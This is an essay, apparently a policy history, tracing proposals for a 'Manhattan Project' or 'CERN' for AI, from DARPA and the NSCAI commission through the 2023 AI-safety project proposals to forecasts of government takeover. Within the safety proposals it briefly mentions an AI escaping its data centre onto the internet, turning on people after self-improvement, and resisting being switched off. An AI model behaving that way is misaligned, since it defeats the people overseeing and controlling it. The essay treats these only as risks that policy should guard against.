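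CERN, however, is not a mission, because it has no deadline and does not close when it makes a discovery. This open-ended model may suit AI research better than Apollo's does, if McCarthy was right that nobody can predict which ideas will matter. But without a fixed goal, "a CERN for AI" could describe almost any large shared facility.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN when she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission described this public-private partnership as a CERN for AI because it would let scientists and smaller companies, not only the biggest firms, train very large models.

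The comparison with CERN is loose, because its physicists do not compete to sell what they find, whereas companies will want to keep the models they train. In November 2025 the Commission launched a closer equivalent, RAISE, a pilot scheme to pool computing power, data and expertise for scientists. It started with €107 million, about half a per cent of the sum planned for the gigafactories.

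## Calls for a crash AI programme in Washington, 2017–2022

Calls for a crash programme reached Washington in 2018, though the early ones were more modest than their wording implied. That year Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published *A 'Manhattan Project' for science research* in The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. His institute had built a search engine that used AI to help scientists find papers, and the title refers to advancing science, not AI. Critics nonetheless later listed the article among demands for a Manhattan Project to develop AI. In July 2026 the government did something closer to Etzioni's title when federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up research with AI, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers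 $5 billion toward AI research*.

### Brachman's remark and DARPA's $2 billion

In September 2018 DARPA held a conference in Washington to celebrate its 60th anniversary. Ron Brachman, who had managed the agency's AI programmes for three years until 2005, said there that "some gigantic Manhattan Project" was probably necessary to create a system as competent as a three-year-old. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon plans to spend $2 billion*, he said engineers had already built expert systems, fairly robust robots and programs that recognised objects in photographs, but had not yet managed to combine these abilities with common sense. Brachman was explaining how hard the problem was, and his remark did not propose a budget or an agency for such a project.

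On the last day, Steven Walker, DARPA's director, announced a campaign called AI Next. It was much smaller and more scattered than the project Brachman had in mind. DARPA (2018) described it as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in "new and existing programs", so some of the money was not new. DARPA's *AI Next* puts the number of programmes at about 50. The Center for Public Integrity reported the sum as up to $2 billion over five years and noted that the Manhattan Project had cost roughly the same before adjusting for inflation, or about $28 billion after. As a share of the economy, $400 million a year was about a two-hundredth of what the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme cost in its peak year.

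DARPA divided AI's history into two waves and hoped to fund a third. In the first, from the 1960s, programmers wrote rules by hand, and the systems were fragile. In the second, from the 1990s, programs learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They could do far more but could not adapt to new conditions or explain their results. DARPA hoped the third wave would produce machines that understood context. A target-recognition system, for example, could give a soldier only an answer and a level of confidence, and Walker wanted one that could also give reasons. Other aims were more mundane, such as vetting people for security clearances within a week. The agency also offered grants of up to $1 million for riskier ideas and gave recipients 18 months to show whether their ideas were feasible.

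The prediction behind the third wave was only partly right. The later systems that could hold a conversation and take on unfamiliar tasks came mostly from companies that scaled up second-wave methods with more data and far more computing power. DARPA was more accurate about explanation, since developers in 2026 still cannot fully explain why their models produce a given answer.

Gregory Allen, who had asked the year before for a surge of money like the one after Sputnik, called the announcement "a massive deal" and the first sign that the country was treating advanced AI as seriously as it needed to, according to Engadget's *Pentagon pledges $2 billion for AI research* (2018). His praise was generous, since only two months earlier the Pentagon had given the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year AI contract worth up to $885 million, with much less publicity.

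### A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt

Congress took a slower route, using the defence authorisation act for 2019 to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which was to recommend ways to advance AI for the country's security and defence. The mandate, set out in NSCAI's *Final Report*, also covered education, international competition, ethics, data and the risks of military use. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose China warnings Allen had taken up, chaired the commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice chair. The other members included Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle.

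Unlike the body that ran the bomb project, the commission could only advise, and it worked largely in public, holding five open plenary sessions and posting more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. Some of that openness was involuntary, because a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the law on advisory committees applied to the commission.

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission wrote that the government knew how to put resources into "audacious technology projects", citing Apollo and the Human Genome Project as precedents. It also warned that federal research spending had fallen back to "pre-Sputnik levels" as a share of GDP, as Tadjdeh (2019) reported. Its more specific complaint was about ordinary research grants and did not depend on the comparison with Apollo. Federal funding for computer science research had grown by 12.7% in five years, while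 the number of tenure-track posts in the field had grown by 118%.

The commission held a conference on 5 November to discuss the findings. The speakers included Senators Chuck Schumer and Joni Ernst, Representatives Elise Stefanik and Kevin McCarthy, the secretaries of energy and defence, and Henry Kissinger. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2019), which represents computing researchers, all of them stressed that the United States urgently needed to lead the world in AI, and many compared the moment to "the forces that drove the Manhattan Project". In that account, the comparison is with the pressure that produced the bomb project, a dangerous rival and little time, so speakers who made it were not necessarily endorsing the project's secrecy or Army control.

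Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, made the largest request. He used the conference to discuss a plan to spend $100 billion over five years on research in AI and other priority technologies. The resulting bill, the Endless Frontier Act, took its name from *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush argued for permanent public support of basic research. Bush had also overseen the early bomb project, but Schumer and his co-sponsors were borrowing from his plans for peacetime. Their bill would have routed the money through the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for university research.

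Congress also talked about mobilisation without naming any precedent. At a U.S. House hearing with four of the commissioners during the 2019–2020 Congress, the hearing's chair described the commission's purpose as a "whole-of-government effort". Schmidt and Work went further in 2021 and demanded "whole-of-nation action", a phrase almost identical to a common English translation of China's *juguo tizhi*. Unlike the Chinese leadership, they wanted companies, universities and allies to take part voluntarily.

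### The comparisons and sums in the final report

NSCAI had changed its mind about Apollo by March 2021, when it published its final report. The executive summary opens by saying that "no comfortable historical reference" captures AI's effect on national security. It rejects comparisons with the race to the Moon, the stealth bomber and even electricity, though it also quotes Thomas Edison on electricity. It argues that AI is a field that reaches into all the others rather than a single breakthrough.

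The commissioners still drew policies from history. They proposed a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the law Congress passed after Sputnik, to pay for thousands of fellowships. They also wanted a Digital Corps patterned on the Army Medical Corps and a White House technology council like the National Security Council. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States had to win against China, but they reserved the word "moonshots" for goals such as discovering vaccines, on which countries should "race together".

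Schmidt and Work cited the Interstate Highway System as a precedent for the spending. They recalled that President Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative, had worked with a Democratic Congress in 1956 to commit $10 billion to it, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars. (The act authorised $25 billion, which would have strengthened their point.) Highways suit the commission's argument better than a Moon landing would, because they are infrastructure that everyone uses, they take decades to build, and nobody expects the country to declare victory on a single day.

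The commission wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That would have put AI close to biomedical research in the federal budget, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*. The commission also wanted the Defense Department's AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025. Schmidt and Work called the combined $40 billion "a modest down payment" and foresaw hundreds of billions in later federal spending. Spending $40 billion a year would have been about a third of Apollo's peak spending relative to the economy, but far more than anyone in government was then spending on AI.

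The commission had an obvious weakness in that its members included executives from companies that sell cloud computing, and it recommended a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing. But its report also warned that consolidation among AI companies stifled competition and so threatened the country's position, as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted.

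### What Congress enacted

Congress had already passed an AI law by the time the final report came out, though nothing in it resembled a crash programme. The National AI Initiative Act took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that also adopted a number of the commission's earlier recommendations. It called for a little more than $1 billion in the first year across three civilian agencies, most of it for the NSF, and modest growth over the next five years. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, observed that Congress was already close to meeting those targets. A central part of the act was a network of public-private research institutes, for which it set no budget. The act also required the NSF to set up a task force to plan shared computing for researchers and students.

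The semiconductor industry fared much better. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided it with about $52 billion, including $39 billion to encourage companies to build factories. The law also contained what was left of Schumer's bill.

| | What the commission recommended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research | $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026 | About $3.3 billion in 2025 |
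| Chip factories | "Perhaps $35 billion" | $39 billion in incentives, under the 2022 act |
| A new technology agency | A National Technology Foundation with $20 billion a year by 2026 | A new technology directorate inside the NSF, with far less money |

The figure for 2025 comes from CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, which puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Voters could see the case for chips more easily than the case for research. A chip factory is built in a particular congressional district, and in 2021 a shortage of chips was already idling car plants. The case for research rested instead on the fear that China would overtake the United States within ten years.

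Private money did most of what the commission had wanted the $32 billion in public money to do, and American companies still had the strongest models at the end of 2026. That weakens the case that the country needed the public money. CSIS argues that public and private spending are complements, because companies pay for late-stage work they can sell and spend too little on research that benefits everyone, such as making AI systems understandable and secure. This is a good argument for a larger research budget, but it does not show that the budget should have been ten times larger.

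Advocates of a national technology strategy kept citing Sputnik after the commission finished. In September 2021 CNAS, the think tank where Allen had worked, released a video on how the US government mobilised people and infrastructure after Sputnik's launch (CNAS, 2021). Schmidt later moved away from the most aggressive version of the idea, and in 2025 he opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### Five objections from 2019

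The most careful early criticism came in a 2019 essay, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Joseph Martin, a historian of physics, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science. They cited Etzioni, Brachman and DARPA as evidence that calls for a crash effort were "thick on the ground", and complained that people who drew the comparison were borrowing the authority of a famous success without earning it. Seven years of progress in AI have strengthened some of their five objections and weakened others.

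They argued first that crash funding for AI would be a much riskier investment than the bomb project. By 1942 physicists understood the nucleus well enough that the bomb needed little new physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. This slightly overstates how settled the physics was. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors fissioned spontaneously too often for the design they had chosen, and they had to reorganise the laboratory around a different one. The larger problem is the conclusion about risk. There is still no accepted theory of intelligence, yet companies found that models improved fairly predictably with more data and computing power, so investors could rely on that trend instead. By 2026 such models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

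Their next objection was that general intelligence, unlike a bomb, is not a constrained problem. Everyone at the Trinity test knew that the device had worked, but researchers cannot agree on how to test animals for general intelligence, let alone machines. Narrower goals, such as recognising faces, have clear criteria but do not form a single project. The objection has held up well as a point about what counts as success, which people in 2026 still dispute, but it is less true of the daily work. A company that trains a larger model faces well-defined engineering problems involving chips, electricity and data, and spends most of its money on them. In that respect AI has become more like the bomb project, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as mostly engineering and construction, though most people who invoke it think of it as science.

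Martin and Halina also pointed to the concentration of talent. Refugees from Central Europe had joined a rising generation of American physicists in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to direct nearly all of them to one task. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies with different incentives. Many who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, they suggested, would be "aghast" if the state moved them to a remote laboratory under strict secrecy. The experts are still divided among rival firms in 2026, but this is less persuasive as an objection, because people who call for a Manhattan Project may want the government to end that division.

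The objection about money has proved the weakest. Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state could spend as much on one technical project as the bomb had cost, and probably only in wartime. They noted that Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion. They expected AI investment to reach the scale of the bomb project only when added up worldwide over several decades. But American investors put $109 billion into AI in 2024 alone, nearly 0.4% of GDP and about the same share as the Manhattan Project or Apollo in its peak year. The money went to many companies instead of one project. Governments behaved much as Martin and Halina had predicted, but almost nobody writing in 2019 foresaw that private investors would spend this much in peacetime.

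Finally, they argued that nothing about AI matched the fear of a Nazi bomb. The essay concedes that Germany's programme was "a dud" and that the Allies did not know it. The urgency therefore came from what people believed about a rival, which can change quickly even if the rival does not. A growing number of Americans have since come to feel that kind of fear, some about China and some about AI itself. Whether or not their fear is justified, the essay's remark that concerns about AI "don't quite reach that scale" applies only to 2019.

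Martin and Halina accepted only one similarity, the most troubling one. The Manhattan Project succeeded at making weapons but failed at managing them. In the Franck Report of 1945, Chicago scientists warned that using the bomb would bring an arms race and damage America's moral authority, but the government ignored their proposals. Martin and Halina concluded that technical specialists often have little influence over what happens to the things they build. This has been only partly true of AI so far, because the leading developers are also company executives who decide when to release their models. The parallel will become closer if governments take over more of those decisions.

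They preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, though they admitted that the grid "lacks a certain flair". Private companies built the grid piecemeal, amid disputes over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison describes how businesses adopt AI well, but it is little help to anyone worried about a sudden advance by one company or country. Two years later the commission rejected electricity as a comparison, although the one it made with highways was similar.

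### How common was the language of a race?

In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, tried to measure how widespread this way of talking was by analysing more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. They found that a growing number of articles framed AI as a competition, but that these made up a declining share of all articles about AI because coverage of other aspects grew faster.

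The second study, *Contending Frames* (2021), compared competition with three other common ways of presenting AI: as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the cause of a world without work. The comparison is useful because histories like this one can make talk of Sputnik seem more widespread than it was. Most readers in those years were at least as likely to see AI presented as a threat to their jobs or a way to get rich.

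Such counts measure how often people met an idea, not how much it mattered. Competition also ranges from a ranking of start-ups to a demand for a national programme, so its frequency is a poor measure of how many people wanted a Manhattan Project. Articles that mention an arms race include those that attack the idea. English-language articles also leave out most of what Chinese officials read, as well as private briefings and emails. The conference of November 2019 might have added only a handful of articles to a collection of thousands, but its attendees included the secretary of defence and the senator who would soon decide which technology bills reached the floor.

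## Oppenheimer and the call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, 2023

Until 2023, people who asked Washington for a Manhattan Project for AI generally wanted the country to have more AI sooner. That spring, a few writers began using the phrase to ask for control over AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March. About a week after GPT-4 came out, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training any more powerful model. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed it. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google and began warning about the dangers.

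The new use of the slogan followed within days. On 6 May, Ian Leslie's newsletter *Better Call Geoff* (2023), about Hinton's resignation, carried the subtitle "Why We Need a Manhattan Project For AI Safety". Politico published an article under nearly the same title on 8 May, and Salon published another on 18 May.

The year's best-known warning about AI came at the end of May, too late to explain these articles. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recalls that most of the leading figures in AI signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. It probably made it easier to compare AI with the bomb that summer, because company chiefs had signed it.

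### Hammond's proposal

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, wrote the Politico article, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. Hammond (2023) admitted that "a Manhattan Project for X" was a cliché that seldom deserved the hype, but thought AI was the exception. His main worry was alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI's goals match those of the people it is supposed to serve. Companies were reluctant to spend millions of dollars training models they could not sell, and few researchers outside the companies could experiment on large models. He therefore saw safety research as a public good that the market would undersupply.

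Hammond's project would bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. With their help, the government would build high-security data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research and to train and test risky models in those centres. Academics would get large models to study. The government would also get a platform to train models for its own use, which Hammond called a hedge against "runaway corporate power". He wanted a leader as tenacious as General Leslie Groves, who ran the original project for the Army.

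A week later he explained how much of the industry this would affect, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He sorted AI work into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Green work, which included almost every existing product, could continue undisturbed. Companies doing orange work, on models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep their models' weights (the trained parameters) private. Companies could do red work, the most dangerous, only in the government's data centres, where they would also work together on "the most powerful AI models to date".

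Hammond openly proposed that the safety project build the most capable models as well as study them. He chose the Manhattan analogy because he wanted the government to build models "far more powerful" than companies could afford, including some suspected of being dangerous. He reasoned that this was the only way to learn what such models could do years before they became cheap enough for everyone. If an AI was going to improve itself suddenly and turn on people, he preferred to find out under controlled conditions. He also wanted researchers to deliberately train some models to misbehave, which he considered too risky for a private company.

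Much of the rest of the money would go to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in its much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of what a neuron did, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Hammond expected the work to need many people and described it as a jobs programme.

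Hammond was asking for the Manhattan Project's powers of compulsion more than for its budget. He thought several billion dollars would be enough to train the experimental models. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, and he put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 money, "pocket change" for the federal government. That figure adjusts for inflation but not for economic growth, and $24 billion in 2023 would have been a far smaller share of GDP than the original project took at its peak.

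### An island, a commission and a San Francisco Project

Ian Hogarth, a British investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, had made a stricter proposal in the Financial Times in April. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) imagined an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from the internet, where experts would try to build AI far beyond human ability. Governments would outlaw all other attempts, and companies could sell the results only after the researchers had proved them safe. He based the idea on CERN. According to a column republished by Today in the Markets, he wanted an international agency to take over AGI research and so end the race between private companies.

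In June the British government put Hogarth in charge of a new £100 million AI taskforce, which became the country's AI Safety Institute. The institute tests companies' models but has no power to stop them building more, so it is very different from the island he had proposed.

Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, called for the American government to nationalize "key parts of AI", by which he meant the most advanced models. His essay appeared in Politico in August 2023, and Portside reprinted it as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. His distrust of technical explanations dated from 2014, when his company's face-recognition program matched a colleague's photograph with one of the colleague's young son. Jennings saw no resemblance. The engineer who had written the algorithm could not explain the match, and neither could Jennings, who had access to all the code and data. He concluded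 that laws requiring transparency would achieve little.

Jennings thought a pause would mainly help China, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow. He wrote that leaving AI to the technology companies would be like President Truman "entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse". He called the whole task "The Manhattan Project, cubed" and proposed a "Humane AI Commission", modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission that replaced the Manhattan Project. A president could announce it within 100 days of the 2025 inauguration.

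Truman's arrangements were less tidy than that, since the Atomic Energy Commission owned the plants but companies ran many of them under contract. An opinion article in The Hill called the commission a cautionary tale and argued for "unfettered experimentation" under light regulation. That remedy doesn't address Jennings's fears, but the commission's history does weaken his case. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. A commission that both built and policed frontier AI would have the same conflict of interest.

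Of the four proposals, only Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) avoided building frontier models. Its author, a sociologist and statistician at the University of Chicago, wanted governments to fund an international "San Francisco Project" to work out how to build safe AI. The project could be a single secure laboratory, a set of university grants or a series of prizes, perhaps including one of a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment.

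| Proposal | Who would build the most powerful models | What companies could still do | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Companies, jointly, in government data centres | Nearly all product work, plus modest advances under audit | National first |
| Hogarth | An international agency, in one facility | Sell systems proved to be safe | International |
| Jennings | The US government | Work on anything but the most advanced models | National |
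| Salon | Companies, as before | Everything | International |

Jennings later backed away from government control. Ufberg reports in *What AI nationalization could really look like* that by June 2026, when Washington was again discussing nationalization, Jennings wanted companies to keep their models but submit the strongest ones to expert review, as drug makers do with their drugs. Hammond told Ufberg that outright nationalization was "going nowhere".

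### How a safety project becomes a capabilities project

A government that built a dangerous model in order to study it would then own the strongest AI in the world, and officials responsible for defence, intelligence or economic growth would want to use it. Hammond's plan allowed for such use, since one of its five functions was to train advanced models for the government's own needs. The original Manhattan Project had also changed its purpose, from deterring Germany to bombing Japan.

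Within two months, Hammond's emphasis had moved from ending a race between companies to winning one between countries, though he still insisted on safety. In *Developing a National AI Strategy*, a July 2023 filing to the White House science office, he again suggested a joint venture of the leading laboratories, "whether analogized to the Manhattan Project or CERN", to stop them racing and let them work together on alignment. But he also wrote that the first nation to develop AGI and deploy it safely might gain permanent economic and technological dominance, and that securing this future must be the primary goal of American strategy.

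Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed that people wanted a Manhattan Project either to advance AI or to constrain it. After a congressional commission recommended such a project to reach AGI, an advocate of alignment research agreed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, asking only that the project prioritize alignment as well as capabilities.

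The advocates of 2023 had seen the problem and answered it in different ways. The Salon article warned that the project must stay "laser-focused" on safety or it would become one more force pushing AI forward. This condition is sensible but hard to keep, because many safety experiments need a powerful model. Hogarth's ban on outside work would remove the commercial race, but it required an agreement that no group of governments was close to making.

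Hammond accepted the risk because he believed that AGI was coming "whether we like it or not", and that a government that refused to build it would only learn about it later. If alignment proved as hard as the pessimists feared, he wrote, either humanity was doomed anyway or the project would produce solid evidence for shutting everything down. This is the best argument for building first, but it assumes that the data centres could contain the AI, and that a government which had spent billions on the world's most powerful AI would heed evidence that it should stop. The atomic scientists who urged restraint in 1945 had little influence on their government.

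### The Senate hearings

Senators were making nuclear comparisons by then, mostly to argue for regulation. On 16 May the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or "more like the atom bomb", whose consequences "continue to haunt us". Hawley said nobody in the room knew, according to the committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

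The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited the Manhattan Project as encouragement at a second hearing on 25 July. Russell, one of the witnesses, had recalled in written evidence how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Blumenthal took up the story and said that people had repeatedly underestimated human ingenuity, giving as examples the Manhattan Project under Oppenheimer and "putting man on the moon". "So, we know how to do big things," he said, and controlling AI was a big thing the country had to do. The full exchange is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024).

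He wanted a regulator that would also fund research on countermeasures, such as ways to deal with an AI that resisted being switched off, but he did not propose a Manhattan Project. He later noted that nearly all AI funding was private and said that the government therefore had an obligation to invest in safety, this time drawing a comparison with seat belts and air bags.

Russell doubted that public money could keep up. He had seen estimates that AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget. (That looks high, since a year of it would exceed all American private investment in AI in 2024.) He wanted the law to redirect the companies' own spending. If regulators could force a system off the market until its maker proved that it would never break a given rule again, a company that did not understand its own models might go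 out of business. This is a serious alternative to a Manhattan Project for safety, because it would make the companies with the most money do the research.

Bengio came closest to asking for such a project. He told the senators that the world should spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. He also wanted research into defences against rogue AI, but warned that it had to be done carefully "so that we don't create the problem that we're trying to solve". His safeguards were nearly the opposite of Groves's methods. He proposed that several secure, non-profit laboratories in different countries try different approaches under joint oversight, perhaps starting with the G7. If one of the governments stopped being democratic, the others could still respond. Like Groves, however, he thought some of the research should be secret.

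The third witness, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, compared AI models with cars and aeroplanes, complex machines that need testing before the public uses them. In September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for legislation centred on a licensing body. Congress did not create the body or fund anything on the scale of Hammond's or Bengio's proposals.

### Oppenheimer in the cinema

Blumenthal mentioned that Oppenheimer had become "a boldface term in popular print". Christopher Nolan's film about him had opened a few days before, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Can we become wisdom, the preserver of worlds?* (2023) called the moment timely. While promoting the film, Nolan said leading AI researchers had told him they were having their own "Oppenheimer moment".

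Some AI researchers had been reading about the bomb well before the film. The Atlantic reported that July that AI researchers treated Richard Rhodes's 1986 history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, almost as a Bible. A New York Times reporter who visited Anthropic found employees who compared themselves to modern Oppenheimers. Rhodes's book opens in London in September 1933 with Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Readers who expect AGI when most people do not can recognise themselves in Szilard, which helps explain the book's appeal. But Szilard also spent years trying to control what he had helped to start, with little success.

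At a 1954 hearing on his loyalty, Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Hinton used to paraphrase the line when people asked why he worked on a potentially dangerous technology, but according to the New York Times he had stopped by the time he left Google. Altman, who in 2019 had compared OpenAI's ambition with that of the Manhattan Project, wrote on Twitter that he had hoped the film Oppenheimer would inspire children to become physicists, but that it had "really missed the mark".

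Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, argued in Scientific American that the United States had ignored Oppenheimer's advice about containing nuclear weapons and must not repeat the mistake with AI (Markey, 2023, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*). He blamed the first mistake on geopolitical fear.

### Karp's opposite lesson

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, thought the country needed more of that fear. His essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023) appeared in the New York Times on 25 July, the day of Blumenthal's second hearing. It opened with Oppenheimer's "bias toward action and inquiry" and quoted the "technically sweet" remark that Hinton had stopped using.

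Karp conceded that worries about AI were "not unjustified". He wanted technical barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, air traffic control or defence networks. But he thought an AI arms race was already under way and that America's adversaries would not pause to debate it. He argued that the country should not avoid "building sharp tools for fear they may be turned against us", and that its technology industry should embrace the military (Fortune, 2023). Karp's company, Palantir, sells software to armed forces, so he was promoting his own business, although he had held these views for years.

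Karp's essay and Markey's article appeared two days apart and drew on the same history, but they disagree mainly about the period after 1945. Karp thought the bomb showed that a democracy should have the decisive weapon first. Markey was more concerned that the American lead lasted four years and an arms race followed. Karp's argument is strongest where a rival is building the same weapon, which was truer of AI for targeting or drones than of AGI in 2023. Russell, who had visited China's main AGI institutions the month before, told the Senate that people had "slightly overstated" the Chinese threat and that most of the systems there were inferior copies of American ones.

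In 2024, Karp and Zamiska made the comparison an explicit call for a new Manhattan Project for battlefield AI, which they repeated the next year in their book *The Technological Republic*. The Nation (2025) saw in the book a new global arms race, fuelled by close collaboration between government and industry. In April 2026, Palantir condensed the book into a 22-point manifesto saying that Silicon Valley owed the country a "moral debt". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had drawn 32 million views. That is probably a much larger audience than any of the safety proposals had.

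### A private and civilian technology

The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, has objected to the whole comparison because AI is mostly private and civilian. Most of AI's hundreds of millions of users want help with their work or homework, and a government that treated AI as a weapon would be wrong about most of what it does. The objection applies to both Karp and Hammond.

Hammond's tiers partly answer it, because they leave ordinary products alone and single out a few of the largest training runs. A stronger reply is that private control is the problem a public project would address. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the state was closely involved in earlier technologies of similar strategic importance, including nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, and argues that companies may be unable to make very powerful AI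 safe. It cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights.

The reply is more convincing for security than for safety. A government knows more than a start-up about keeping out foreign spies, although Soviet agents did infiltrate Los Alamos. It has no such advantage in alignment, where the companies have most of the experts and nearly all of the computing power. The RAND finding also supports government assistance, which could be much less than a central project.

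*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is a thought experiment in which an American wartime leader tries to buy two atomic bombs from a private company called McBombalds. Oppenheimer replies that he and the board are not comfortable with using them on Japanese cities. Readers will disagree about whether such a refusal would have been a good thing.

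## The forecast that frontier AI will become a government project

Hogarth and Jennings argued in 2023 that governments ought to take charge of the most advanced AI. Other writers predict that governments will do so, and many of them also have a view on whether it would be good. Someone who advocates a takeover has to show that the state would do better than the companies, but predicting one requires evidence that officials will notice in time, want control as well as access, and be able to get it.

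### Bostrom on state interest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the prediction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly surpasses the best human minds. He thought governments would probably try to nationalize, for security reasons, any domestic project they believed was close to building such a system. He also thought a powerful state might try to steal or destroy a project abroad.

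The forecast depended on governments anticipating the breakthrough. Bostrom thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, and that AI research would be difficult to monitor because it might need only a personal computer. That difficulty has largely gone, because companies now train frontier models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Outsiders still find it hard to tell how close these models are to any particular threshold.

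### The runway and the sprint

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked what would make a state start a crash programme for AGI. They called the crucial period a "runway". It begins when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and understand the remaining problems well enough for a huge engineering effort to produce AGI. A "sprint" is a state's attempt to build it this way within a few years.

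The idea depends on what they call a problem's surface area, meaning how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. A decade later the task had separated into specific problems such as enrichment and metallurgy, and money could speed up work on all of them.

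Levin and Maas set a rough threshold for a sprint at ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took a share of GDP that would have equaled about $80 billion a year in 2020. CERN's largest collider had cost about $475 million a year to build. The essential features of a sprint were massive funding and strategic urgency. It did not need a remote laboratory, since a government might secretly fund private companies instead.

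Some forecasters expected governments to change course abruptly. As long as every state believes that no amount of money would produce AGI, states give up little by cooperating. Once one state decides that a sprint to build AGI could work, it has to assume that its rivals can sprint too, so it may start first even if it is unsure. This could happen even if no state wanted AGI for aggressive purposes.

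The paper proposes six signs that the runway is near:

- Researchers have divided AGI into well-defined sub-problems.
- They can estimate how much performance a given amount of computing power or data will buy.
- Progress depends more on capital than on rare insights.
- Several promising approaches can go ahead in parallel.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Laboratories or governments start behaving differently, for example by seeking far larger budgets or turning suddenly nationalistic about AI research.

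In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget. Several signs of the runway have since appeared, including fairly predictable gains from scale and far larger budgets. But Levin and Maas had assumed that the private sector could not afford a sprint. Companies began something like a sprint themselves, which removed one of the main reasons for governments to step in, namely that nobody else could pay.

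### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known version of the forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. He says this was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document that the company considered sensitive. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he then launched an AGI investment fund alongside a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*. The fund gave him a financial interest in AI's progress, though not obviously in a government takeover.

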